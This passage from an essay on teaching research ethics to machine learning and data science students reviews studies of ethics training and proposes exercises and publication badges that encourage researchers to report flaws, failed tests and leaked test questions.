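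Yuan, Vanea and colleagues (2020), in *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers*, describe a doctoral programme in health data science at Oxford. First-year students must assess the ethical impact of each of their two group projects and two individual projects. Halfway through the second year, they present an ethical assessment of their own doctoral research to their classmates and supervisors. A supervisor who has heard a student describe a risk will find it harder to treat that risk as new a week before a deadline. The only evidence that this works is the reflections of two students, who also helped write the paper, and Yuan and colleagues say it is too early to know whether graduates will behave differently.

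Bezuidenhout and Ratti (2024), in *Character comes from practice*, want to build ethics into routine tasks, because standard courses on research conduct can lead scientists to see ethics as boxes to tick. For example, a data scientist cleaning health data may prefer records that were digital from the start, since scanned ones are full of gaps. But digital records may come mostly from wealthy areas, so this choice can leave poorer patients out. Students clean data often, so they have many chances to practise noticing such problems. The same approach could make checking for leaked test questions as routine as checking a patient's wristband.

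A course could combine these ideas by having each student check a current project in their own lab, write a page about any problem they find and get a written reply from their adviser. This exercise would share the weaknesses of the compulsory error reports at Wayne State, but students might choose more serious problems if the adviser first wrote about one of their own. Participants at the NeurIPS workshop worried that publishing mistakes could hurt junior researchers' careers, and suggested that senior researchers start by writing about flaws in their own past papers.

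Advisers might be more willing if they gained something. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* describes a journal that began printing a badge on papers whose authors followed good practice, such as sharing data. The share of papers with public data reportedly rose from 3% to 39%. A machine learning conference could offer a badge for reporting failed tests and leaked questions, which would give the adviser in the example a reason to want both scores in the paper.
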